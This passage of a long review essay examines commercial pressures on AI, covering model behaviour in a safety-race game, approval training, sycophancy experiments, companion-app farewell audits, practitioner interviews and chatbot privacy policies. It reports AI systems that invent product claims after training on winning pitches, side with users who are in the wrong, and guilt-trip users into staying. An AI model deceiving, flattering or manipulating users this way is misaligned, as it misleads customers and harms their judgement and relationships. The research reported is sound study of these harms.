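These volunteers also differ from executives in ways that could easily matter. They played for a couple of pounds, had two minutes for each decision and answered to no board or regulator. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it. An executive has far more to gain from winning and far more to lose from a disaster, so it is hard to say whether executives would take more risk or less. The experiment makes it plausible that one company's shortcut leads its rival to take one, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in the AI industry.

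### The same race with AI players

Pham and colleagues, including both researchers behind the human experiment, had seven language models play the same game. The models behaved very differently from one another over the first five rounds.

| Players | Share of moves that were Unsafe |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
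| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average but behaves differently. People responded mainly to their rival's last move, whereas GPT-5.4-nano's choices were only weakly related to its rival's last move. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while people's choices hardly differed between the two. People also differed from one another much more than copies of any one model did.

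When the researchers' instructions described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own taste for risk had made almost no difference.

Two of the models also played in groups of three, four and five. Their Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of rivals, although many race models predict that it would. This is weak evidence against the race models, because adding players also changed the payoffs and made the instructions longer.

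The AI players may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the position after a move only 22% of the time. The seven models in the comparison may have done better, but the differences between them are still a good reason not to treat one language model as a stand-in for people.

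### Training a model to sell

A company's chatbot can start deceiving customers without the company intending it. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to win customers, votes or likes would make it less truthful.

The experiment used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, speeches for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. Its instructions required it to stay faithful to the facts. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played all the readers from short character sketches, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

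El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that most readers preferred. In one variant, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. They compared the trained and untrained models on new items and used GPT-4o to check the outputs for misrepresentation, invented figures and other problems.

The training rewarded winning pitches, including some that were untrue. The untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention what the case was made of. After training on winning pitches, the model referred to "high-quality materials". After training on the comments as well, it described the case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

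According to the paper's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist language, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

Sales were measured in contests between two pitches, so a 6.3% increase means that the trained model won 56.3% of them instead of half. The summary combines results from different models. The Llama model that gained 6.3% in sales became only 5.7% more deceptive, while the 14.0% increase in deception comes from another Llama model, which gained 5.9% in sales. In the election task, the gain in votes comes from Llama, but the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen, which gained 2.4% in votes. Only the social media figures all come from the same model.

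The table keeps each model's gains and harms together, for the training method that used readers' comments.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Problem counted | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Invented figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
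| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Invented figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Invented figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Most of the changes are small. Llama's 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two of the runs GPT-4o flagged the same share of Llama's pitches before and after training. The share of Qwen's social media posts with invented figures roughly tripled in every run, which is much more convincing, but the share fell for Llama. The check for invented figures is crude because it counts any number that isn't in the source, even a true one.

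El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated readers defined only by age, sex, education, income and type of home area. Misrepresentation and populist language again rose on average. Invented figures in election speeches showed no average change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The side effects of optimising a model for approval therefore depend on the audience.

Another limitation is that El and Zou compared trained models only with untrained ones, not with models trained on pitches picked at random. Any further training can make a model a little less careful, so some of the harm may come from the extra training itself rather than from training on winning pitches.

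El and Zou tested whether real people would respond like the simulated customers by showing 38 volunteers pairs of product descriptions and asking which would make them more likely to buy. The volunteers preferred the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had preferred it 55.9% of the time, so they were a fair guide to which pitch sounds better.

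These experiments provide weaker evidence about what happens after a sale. A real customer who receives a watch case that isn't silicone can return it, leave a bad review and shop elsewhere. The volunteers spent no money and never saw the products. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might reduce the problem by punishing invented claims. Such punishment would probably work better for watch cases than for medical advice, where a customer may never learn that a claim was false.

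A model can gain approval and lose accuracy in the same round of training. A company's sales figures will show only the gain, but checking for false claims before release could reveal the loss. Better testing would help here even if nobody's incentives changed.

### Advice that takes the user's side

The best evidence that pleasing users can harm them comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured sycophancy in 11 leading models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided in every case that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

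The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

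People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt 25% more certain that they were right, a rise of about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, where certainty rose by 43% and 62% and willingness to make amends fell by 21% and 28%. In messages that participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

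Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic chatbot slightly more. In the live conversations, they were 13% more willing to come back to it with similar questions. Some described it as objective or fair.

The experiment by Cheng and colleagues resembles the invented A/B test about a quarrel with a sister. Participants rated the sycophantic version higher and were more willing to use it again. The researchers detected the harm only because they also asked participants about their relationship with the other person.

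Some obvious fixes did not help. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but did not weaken its effect on their judgement. Replacing a warm, human style with a neutral one made no clear difference to their judgement either. To reduce that effect, a company would probably have to change what the chatbot says, not just its tone or labels.

These numbers have several limitations. Each participant saw only one kind of chatbot, so nobody chose between the two, and people who could compare them might have noticed the flattery. The study also had no neutral version, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show the difference between endorsement and criticism, and part of that difference may be due to criticism making people less sure of themselves. Some participants in the live conversations may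 have been in the right, and for them an apology would not necessarily have been the better outcome.

The experiments also measured only what people intended straight after a single conversation, not whether they later apologised or used the chatbot again. But their volunteers were ordinary adults asking a chatbot about a quarrel, as real customers do. That makes them much better stand-ins than the ordinary adults in the race experiment, whose choice between Safe and Unsafe was unlike what executives do.

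### Leaving a companion app

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend, partner or confidant. They usually earn money from subscriptions, advertisements or in-app purchases, and longer use can increase revenue from all three. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what the apps do when a user tries to leave.

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. About 12% of conversations in two sets of chats with AI companions contained a farewell, as did 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so an app can often tell when its most engaged users are about to leave.

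The researchers then audited six popular apps, including Replika, Character.ai and Chai. In 1,200 conversations, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. In 37% of cases, the companion replied with what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation. Sometimes the companion tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, or hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie. In the most coercive replies, it acted as if it could physically stop the user from going.

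De Freitas and colleagues call these "real farewells" in their summary, but no real customers took part in the audit. The apps' replies were real, so the audit does show that the apps produced such messages. Customers might receive them more or less often than the audit found, because GPT-4o's short, friendly chats may not resemble the conversations of someone who has used an app for months. The audit also can't show whether companies intended the tactic. A company might have written it into the model's instructions, or the model might have learned it from fiction and from other users' conversations.

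Four preregistered experiments with 3,300 American adults tested whether manipulative farewells work. People who received one stayed longer and wrote more after saying goodbye than people who received an ordinary farewell. The largest effect was a 14-fold increase in engagement, though Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) notes that only some of the increases were that large. Because people normally write very little after saying goodbye, a 14-fold increase can still mean a short conversation.

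The researchers traced the extra engagement to curiosity and to anger at being pressured to stay, not to enjoyment. An angry reply to a chatbot counts as engagement just as a happy one does. This is good evidence for the claim in economic theory that more use doesn't necessarily mean a better product.

The final experiment found that the same tactics could also hurt the company. People felt more manipulated, were more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, and were more likely to think the company could be legally liable. Coercive or needy messages did the most damage. Curiosity hooks look safer for a company, but De Freitas (2026) adds, in a talk also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, that they work less well once people suspect manipulation.

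The experiment gives only limited support for the idea that the market will solve the problem because users will leave manipulative apps. It measured extra engagement by what participants did, but quitting only by what they said they would do. The participants had also only just started using the chatbot and could leave without losing anything. Someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for a year may find it much harder to leave, and may also be the customer the company most wants to keep.

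### Four weeks with a chatbot

In 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, led by Cathy Mengying Fang, ran a four-week trial of 981 people. They randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The trial comes closer than a single conversation could to showing whether months of use leave people lonelier or healthier.

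In the revised version of the paper, neither the kind of voice nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect on these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on them, whichever group they were in. The trial assigned the voice and the topic at random, but participants largely decided for themselves how long to talk, so this result doesn't prove that heavy use harms people. Heavy use may have made some of them lonelier, or lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ordinary use helped or harmed people overall.

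The trial is evidence against the idea that an engaging voice alone does large and rapid damage to the average user. It can't rule out slower harm, or serious harm to a small number of people. If a group makes up one in a thousand users, a trial of 981 people would include only about one of its members, but a product with a billion users would have a million of them.

An AI company could find out much more by offering randomly chosen customers a daily reminder to take a break, leaving others without one, and asking both groups about their sleep, friendships and mood six months later. This would need little more than the A/B testing system that companies such as OpenAI already use to choose between model versions.

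## What practitioners say in interviews and surveys

Researchers have also asked thousands of engineers, managers and ethics specialists how their employers treat responsible AI work, because experiments with volunteers can't show what happens inside an AI company. Responsible AI work covers fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and related aims in AI products. Most of the studies report that employers give it lower priority than finishing products.

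### A review of 161 studies

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies published between 2019 and August 2025. They started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases, and followed citations until nothing new turned up. Every study had to involve people working in industry. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 papers, with an average of 27 participants. Only two papers used controlled experiments and three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work and asks questions.

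More than 120 of the papers mention that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners described understaffed teams and timetables set by the people building the product, which left time for only a shallow check for bias. Managers often pushed back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some staff burned out, and others moved to better-funded projects.

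Giving checks lower priority is not necessarily a fault, since a carmaker can employ more people to build cars than to crash-test them and still make safe cars. The reports of managers pushing back are stronger evidence of a problem, because they describe a direct choice between a check and a launch date. The 120 papers may not be independent evidence, since most participants are anonymous and several papers may describe the same large companies. Asking about obstacles also makes participants more likely to report them.

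Another explanation, besides money, is that practitioners lack the knowledge or training to do the work well. Deng and colleagues counted papers describing this problem separately and again found more than 120. Some developers tried to make a model fair to women by deleting the column that recorded sex, which doesn't work if other columns reveal it. Others ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without knowing what the measures meant.

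*AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from interviews with 18 developers and a survey of 86, all of whom build software on models trained by others. The developers were well aware of safety problems but often did too little about them, especially when choosing which model to use. The main obstacle was a lack of clear guidance. These companies may be missing harms rather than ignoring them, although they could pay for training if they wanted their staff to know more.

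The review also found progress. Before about 2022, many developers told researchers that fairness had nothing to do with their work. Those who tested whether a system worked worse for some groups often did so because one colleague cared or outsiders had found a problem. Since 2023, more practitioners have described regular tests, specialist staff and written records of a model's failures. At some companies, keeping those records counts towards an employee's performance targets.

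The best evidence of growing awareness comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, so a change in who took part can't explain the result. They thought their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Other evidence of progress is weaker. Some of the recent accounts of regular testing come from fairness specialists, who are the most likely to have a testing routine.

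Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, whose parent company sells AI products, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed. Microsoft employees might play down bad news about the industry, and specialists in responsible AI might exaggerate the need for more work in their field. The main finding reflects badly on the industry, so the first bias doesn't seem to have had much effect.

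### Promotions for releasing products

Most of the papers in the review describe pressure in general terms. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) examines it in more detail, through interviews with 25 product managers in the United States and a survey of 303 people in product management in several countries. Product managers are the middle managers who set a product's priorities, allocate its resources and prepare it for release.

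One interviewee, whom the paper calls Jae, said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". An employee who has to stop a release and gets no advice on fixing the problem loses the chance of promotion. Another interviewee, Jack, said that the targets used to judge employees were all about growth and speed. Rewards like these can make a product manager hurry more than even a profit-minded shareholder would want.

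Other product managers assumed that somebody else was dealing with the matter. An interviewee called Peter said he trusted that a product had been checked because so many teams had to approve it before it reached the market. Earlier studies had found that engineers regard product managers as the people who decide ethical questions, but these product managers thought that their superiors decided and that their own job was to uphold existing rules. If everyone assumes that someone else is responsible, many teams can handle a product without anyone asking whether it is safe.

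The survey asked which responsible practices people had adopted in their work with generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

| Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Considering and protecting data privacy | 47% |
| Taking training in responsible AI | 43% |
| Asking about the data or model to learn its limits | 38% |
| Documenting data or models, or similar steps towards transparency | 31% |
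| Using methods that help explain a model's output | 30% |
| Testing for fairness or bias | 30% |
| Auditing generative AI tools | 25% |
| Adversarial testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | 14% |
| None of these | 20% |

Smith and colleagues conclude that managers can take steps that need few resources on their own, but need their employer's support for steps that need many. The table fits this fairly well, although training, which the researchers put in the second group, ranks second. The low figure for adversarial testing is less alarming given who took the survey. Fewer than half of the respondents described themselves as product managers, many worked in industries such as retail and manufacturing, and using a chatbot at work was enough to qualify.

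Respondents whose employers had a policy on generative AI had 14 times the odds of doing adversarial testing. The paper's summary describes them as "up to fourteen times more likely" to do it, which overstates the difference, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5% of respondents without a policy did such testing, 14 times the odds would mean that about 42% of those with one did, making them less than nine times as likely to do it. The result also doesn't show that writing a policy leads to testing, since a company that takes the risks seriously would probably do both.

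The survey gives less support than the interviews to the idea that incentives are the main problem. Only 37% of respondents listed a lack of incentives among their difficulties, while 77% said it was unclear what responsible use looked like. But 27% answered "None" to the same question, which brings the last two shares to more than 100%, so either some people ticked both boxes or one of the figures is wrong.

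### Persuading without authority

Staff hired for responsible AI work have a reason to raise problems but usually cannot stop a release. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI staff at technology companies. Their colleagues were generally friendly and said they wanted to help, but problems arose when a recommendation would take time, because senior managers had set launch dates with investors' expectations in mind.

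The ethics workers therefore relied on persuasion. One, called Dave in the paper, found out who had the most influence on a product team before presenting results to it. Another, Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. Teams could follow advice most easily while a product was still an idea, but they often asked for it only after training the model.

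Company targets made it harder to argue for changes that would prevent harm. James, a doctoral student, had interned at a company that made its money from engagement, where his team looked for evidence that slowing users down would prevent harm. To convince anyone, the team had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by acting, and James never saw evidence that strong. The team didn't need such evidence for a change that raised engagement, because the company counted higher engagement as success.

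James also had three different bosses in three months. Software companies reorganise often so that they can move people quickly to new projects. This especially harms employees whose influence depends on knowing the right people, because they have to start again each time.

Between February and July 2023, when many companies were hurrying to add generative AI to their products, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight American companies for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024). One scientist joined a major launch three months before release and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company already had clear ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure.

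The same scientist described a dispute over another generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive requests and answers. The product team refused because it saw the ability to handle them as an exciting feature to sell, but it accepted more cautious advice about other parts of the system.

Participants also said that some of the faults that made headlines after generative AI products came out were already known inside the companies, which had not made fixing them a priority. This supports the claim that companies knew of the risks when they released the products, but the evidence that money was the deciding factor is mixed. In some cases the product team and the ethics staff had different goals. In others, people argued that they needed to see how the public used the product and that waiting would be too cautious.

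Several participants who lacked authority did not want it. They thought their job was to supply good information and that product managers were better placed to weigh it against cost and usefulness. Those who wanted to change a product found that legal risk was their best argument. One said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of disagreement among executives.

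### Decoupling and ethics washing

Sociologists use the term decoupling for a gap between the policies an organisation announces and what its staff do. Ali and colleagues point out that a gap can also open when staff follow a policy but it fails to achieve its purpose. For example, a company that promises to test every product for bias has the first kind of gap if its product teams skip the tests, and the second if they run the tests, file the results and release the product unchanged.

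Ahlawat and colleagues found much more of the second problem than a reader of company principles might expect. At one company, the ethics team built a fairness measure into the A/B testing system so that engineers would see it beside the business results. A participant said that getting people to act on it was a separate problem. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. That figure sounds worse than it is, because one ignored recommendation in a long career is enough for an auditor to be counted.

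Ethics washing means promoting an ethical image for the sake of reputation when a company's practice doesn't match it. It is a more serious accusation than decoupling, which can happen without any wish to mislead, because staff are overworked or nobody has told them how to apply a principle. Interviews are a good way to find gaps between promises and practice, but they are poor evidence of motive because the people who write a company's public promises rarely take part.

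A director called Siva told Ali and colleagues in an interview that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because the company was well managed and fairness issues rarely surfaced. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised the part of the company where he worked for racial bias in its algorithms. Siva may have been protecting his employer, or he may not have known, and it is hard to tell which.

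Ali and colleagues reject the idea that ethics teams are only for show, because their interviewees did sometimes change products, though their success depended heavily on whom they happened to deal with. It depended less on individuals at the companies with the most developed systems in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues. Product teams there had to pass an ethics review before release, just as they had to pass privacy and security reviews. Senior managers read the documents closely enough to ask whether a team had picked only its best results.

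Smith and colleagues call closing this gap "recoupling", and a product manager in their study described an example. His company used a tool that recorded each request for data, how the data had been collected and its licence terms. Once a request was approved, its number went into the product's record, where security or compliance staff could look it up. Such a system gives employees a reason to follow the policy even when their manager is thinking about the launch date.

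### Founders and their investors

Much of the pressure on start-ups comes from outside the company. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 young American companies before ChatGPT was released. Many of them cared about careful science, but investors and customers often lacked the knowledge to appreciate it or were more interested in the business. Two founders said that when they explained the science behind their products, investors dismissed the products as school or science projects.

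Some founders responded by choosing flattering numbers. One said that accuracy had to be at least 90% and that this could mean switching from "top 3" to "top 5" accuracy. Top 3 accuracy is how often the correct answer is among the model's three best guesses, and top 5 accuracy is how often it is among the best five. If the correct answer is among a model's first three guesses 84 times out of 100, and is its fourth or fifth guess another 7 times, the switch raises the reported accuracy from 84% to 91% without changing the model.

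Another founder used varied data so that the company's model would work in more situations. The model then looked less accurate than those of competitors who had used simpler, less realistic data. Investors who can't recognise quality create the same problem as the buyers in Anderson's account of software security.

Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies hoping to sell them for much more, also added pressure. One founder recalled that investors in a previous company wanted publicity to raise the next round of money at a higher price, even though the business needed to grow slowly. Founders have a reason to blame investors for their own exaggerations, but this account is consistent with how venture capital funds make money.

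The same study contains good evidence that founders can resist pressure from investors and clients. Some turned away investors whose plans or values clashed with theirs, and one refused requests from clients. Others avoided venture capital and raised money from many small investors, who had little direct control over the company. Most of those who discussed privacy rules supported them, and some thought protecting privacy gave them an advantage over slower competitors. One company had stayed out of places with strict privacy laws, but its founder admitted this could work only for a while.

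Companies with other sources of money can resist commercial pressure more easily. A founder with six months of cash left can't easily turn down the only investor who has made an offer. Deng and colleagues report that start-ups generally find it harder than large technology companies to support responsible AI work, because they are trying to survive and have no specialist team.

### Whether doing right costs money

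Some practitioners deny that there is much conflict. Dave, the ethics worker who looked for influential colleagues, often met engineers who feared that making a model fairer would make it less accurate, but he had not seen that happen. Several product managers told Ahlawat and colleagues that a lack of ethics work was holding AI products back, because businesses would not buy a model that invented facts or insulted their customers.

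Practitioners know their products well, but their experience is a biased sample of ethical problems. Ethics teams told Ahlawat and colleagues that they chose projects that also helped the product, because those were the ones managers would accept. The changes they completed were therefore likely to be cheap or profitable. One product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get the work done if a change would clearly hurt the product's results and there was no legal risk soon.

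Researchers and practitioners also disagree about whether to promote responsible AI by arguing that it is profitable. Deng and colleagues describe one side, which holds that trust, a good reputation and fewer lawsuits are worth money in the long run and that companies should make this central to their strategy. Many practitioners say this argument is one of their main ways of persuading senior managers. Keeping users' data private protects them just as well when the company does it out of self-interest.

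Critics reply that appealing to profit changes the work itself. Some companies have adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, and others have followed ethical practices only where these suited the business. Practitioners in many of the studies said that appeals to profit tended to produce shallow compliance. Ahlawat and colleagues found the same at the companies they studied and called it "minimum viable ethics", after the software industry's habit of releasing the simplest version of a product that works. As teams shifted to legal compliance, fewer people worked on explaining decisions to users. Projects that would help a small group of users were hard to justify because they barely changed the company's overall figures.

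Both sides are right about different kinds of harm. A business case is honest and useful when carelessness would hurt the company itself, for instance by driving away its largest customers, but it fails when the harm falls on other people. In the invented example of a $30 million delay, an employee who could argue only from profit would have to exaggerate the company's losses or keep quiet.

Most ethics workers, however, can't freely choose which arguments to use. If managers listen only to appeals to profit, giving up those appeals would mean losing the profitable improvements as well as the unprofitable ones. Ethics workers therefore have good reason to make the business case, but that doesn't mean they should expect it to be enough.

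### Who takes part, and what they can know

People who agree to an interview differ from those who don't. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get their 25 interviews, and many of those who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 developers through a website for sharing AI models, and 13 took part. They found their other five participants through people they knew.

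Interviews and surveys may make companies look worse than they are, because people who care about ethics or resent how an employer treated them may be keener to talk. They may also make companies look better, since the people with the most damaging stories may have contracts that forbid them to talk. Recruitment can also affect the answers. Ali and colleagues told participants that they were interested in barriers and challenges, which invites complaints. A large Californian technology company forwarded the invitation to Smith and colleagues' interviews, and Google funded the study, although the researchers promised that the company would not see the data.

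Responsible AI specialists, engineers and designers take part in these studies much more often than executives, lawyers or the people who buy AI systems for companies. The specialists know what they recommended and what the company released, but often don't know how the company decided. When Ahlawat and colleagues asked how product teams reached their final decisions, participants often admitted they had little insight into the process. Someone whose advice was rejected may well think the reason was money when it was actually a technical problem or a disagreement about the risk.

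The research also comes mostly from a few rich Western countries. Deng and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the United States. They report in one place that 130 of the 161 papers (about 80%) include participants from the country, and in another that 38% of the studies recruited there. Only nine papers include participants from Asia, although China has some of the world's leading AI companies.

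The limited evidence suggests that attitudes may differ between countries. In one comparison, American technology workers worried that large datasets would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese workers hoped they would narrow income gaps between regions. Deng and colleagues treat the Chinese answers as a sign of low awareness, but those answers could equally reflect a considered judgement about what the technology will do.

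Accounts published in 2026 often rely on older interviews. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), published in October, draws on interviews with 57 AI professionals about, among other things, whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. Thirty of the interviews took place in 2021 and 27 in 2023. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation finished in December 2025 and posted online the following June, is more recent. It reports that practitioners described pressure to put speed and efficiency ahead of ethical reflection. The complaint matches those in the earlier studies, but it comes from only nine people.

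Most of the studies in the large review concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that make predictions about people, and few look at generative AI. Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies where researchers still need to study how this work is done. Those companies may be better than the rest of the industry because they employ many safety specialists, or worse because they are under more pressure to release the next model first.

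## What audits of released products find on privacy and security

Outsiders can read the terms that users accept and test a product's security once it is on sale, even if no one at the company agrees to talk. An audit alone rarely shows whether a problem came from a choice made for money, a mistake, or a risk that users understood and accepted.

### What chatbot companies allow themselves to do

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines the terms of six American companies that by some estimates supply nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened an account with each chatbot to see what new users are shown. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, mainly against the principles of California's consumer privacy law.

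The table gives their results, including a change that Anthropic announced before they published.

| Company | Trains on consumers' chats by default | Offers a way to opt out | Keeps chats indefinitely | Trains on under-18s' chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Probably | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | Accepts no users under 18 |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Only if they opt in |
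| Meta | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated |

Some of these findings are firmer than others. Amazon's policies did not mention AI training, so King and colleagues relied on a notice in the chatbot itself. They write that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats. One of the four, Google, asks teenagers first. The researchers inferred the practice at the other three because those companies accept teenagers and describe no special treatment for them. They add that all six seem to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks, so a "No" in the retention column covers only ordinary chats.

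A privacy policy shows what a company permits itself to do, which could be more than it does, because lawyers write "may" to keep options open. Only Microsoft's documents described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training, but other companies might do this without mentioning it.

The audit is strong evidence that most users don't knowingly accept these terms. The researchers had to read six documents to learn what OpenAI did with chats. Few customers will do that, and people can hardly have accepted a risk described in terms they never saw.

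The companies treat business customers differently, typically keeping their data out of training unless they opt in. King and colleagues describe this as privacy by default for paying customers, but individuals who pay don't get it. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks in language models, reports that OpenAI trains on Plus subscribers' chats unless they opt out. A large firm has lawyers and can take its contract elsewhere, while a person with a $20 subscription has much less influence. The difference is consistent with companies protecting privacy where losing a customer would be expensive. But businesses also have more to lose from a leak, because they hold trade secrets and their own clients' data.

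Begeek's *Données personnelles* (September 2026) reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok all still used conversations for training by default. Each has its own privacy settings, but turning training off does not erase what a user has already shared. Meta's rules vary by country.

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) compared successive versions of privacy policies and found that the stated scope of data use for training was expanding. For example, Anthropic wrote in February 2025 that it also processes personal data about people who don't use its products. Some of this expansion may be franker disclosure of old practices, since models trained on web pages have always contained data about non-users.

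### Anthropic changes its default

Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. In August 2025, its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that the company would start training on new and resumed chats from its free and paid consumer plans if users allowed it. Anthropic would keep those chats for five years instead of 30 days. Business, government and education customers were exempt. The company said the data would make Claude better at coding and reasoning and help it detect scams and abuse.

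Users could already choose whether Anthropic trained on their chats, so the change, which Anthropic described as giving them a choice, affected people who don't make one. Existing users saw a pop-up with a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller training switch that was already on, according to ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* (2025). If only one user in ten ever changes such a switch, the company can train on the chats of a tenth of its users when the switch starts off and nine-tenths when it starts on, even though nobody's opinion about privacy has changed. In Anthropic's favour, everyone had to answer the pop-up to keep using Claude, which is better notice than a quiet edit to a policy.

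The change was plainly deliberate, but there is less evidence about the motive. When Loizos (2025), in *Anthropic users face a new choice*, asked what had prompted it, Anthropic pointed to its announcement. The reason Anthropic gives there is both commercial and helpful to users, because a model that writes better code is worth more to the company and to its users. Whether the exchange is good for users depends on how much the extra chats improve Claude, and Anthropic gave no figure for that.

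It is technically possible to offer an AI product without training on customers' chats. King and colleagues note that Apple does not train its models on users' data and that Proton, a privacy company, keeps no logs of chats. Neither example proves much about Anthropic, since Apple makes most of its money from selling devices and Proton sells privacy.

### Meta's use of chats for advertising

The link to money is more direct at Meta, which gets nearly all of its revenue from advertisers. Meta (2025) announced that from December 16, 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see on its platforms. More than a billion people were using Meta AI each month. Meta said it aimed to make recommendations more relevant.

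Meta gave users several weeks' notice that it would use their AI chats to personalise content and advertisements, and pointed them to its existing advertising controls. It also promised not to use chats about sensitive subjects such as religion, health and politics to personalise advertisements, according to Digital Watch's *Meta to use AI interactions for content and ad recommendations*. But users in the United States could not opt out, and 36 civil society groups asked the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to suspend the practice.

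The best evidence about Meta's reasons comes from the places where it did not make the change. Naidu (2026), in *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech*, found that Meta left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. People there presumably like relevant posts as much as Americans do, so Naidu's explanation, stricter rules and enforcement, is the most plausible. Meta could therefore offer its assistant without using the chats for advertising, but it used them where the law was less strict. This is good evidence that Meta made the choice for profit, but it doesn't show that Americans are worse off, since some of them may prefer advertisements for things they want.

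Someone who reads the notice and keeps chatting has accepted the terms only in a limited sense, because the only way to refuse is to stop using the assistant. The notice does not help people whom other users discuss. Facebook's revised policy also covers what others tell the AI about a person, according to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*. The siblings Ann and Ben face the same problem in the economic model of data sales, where one person's consent exposes the other.

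### Advertising in ChatGPT

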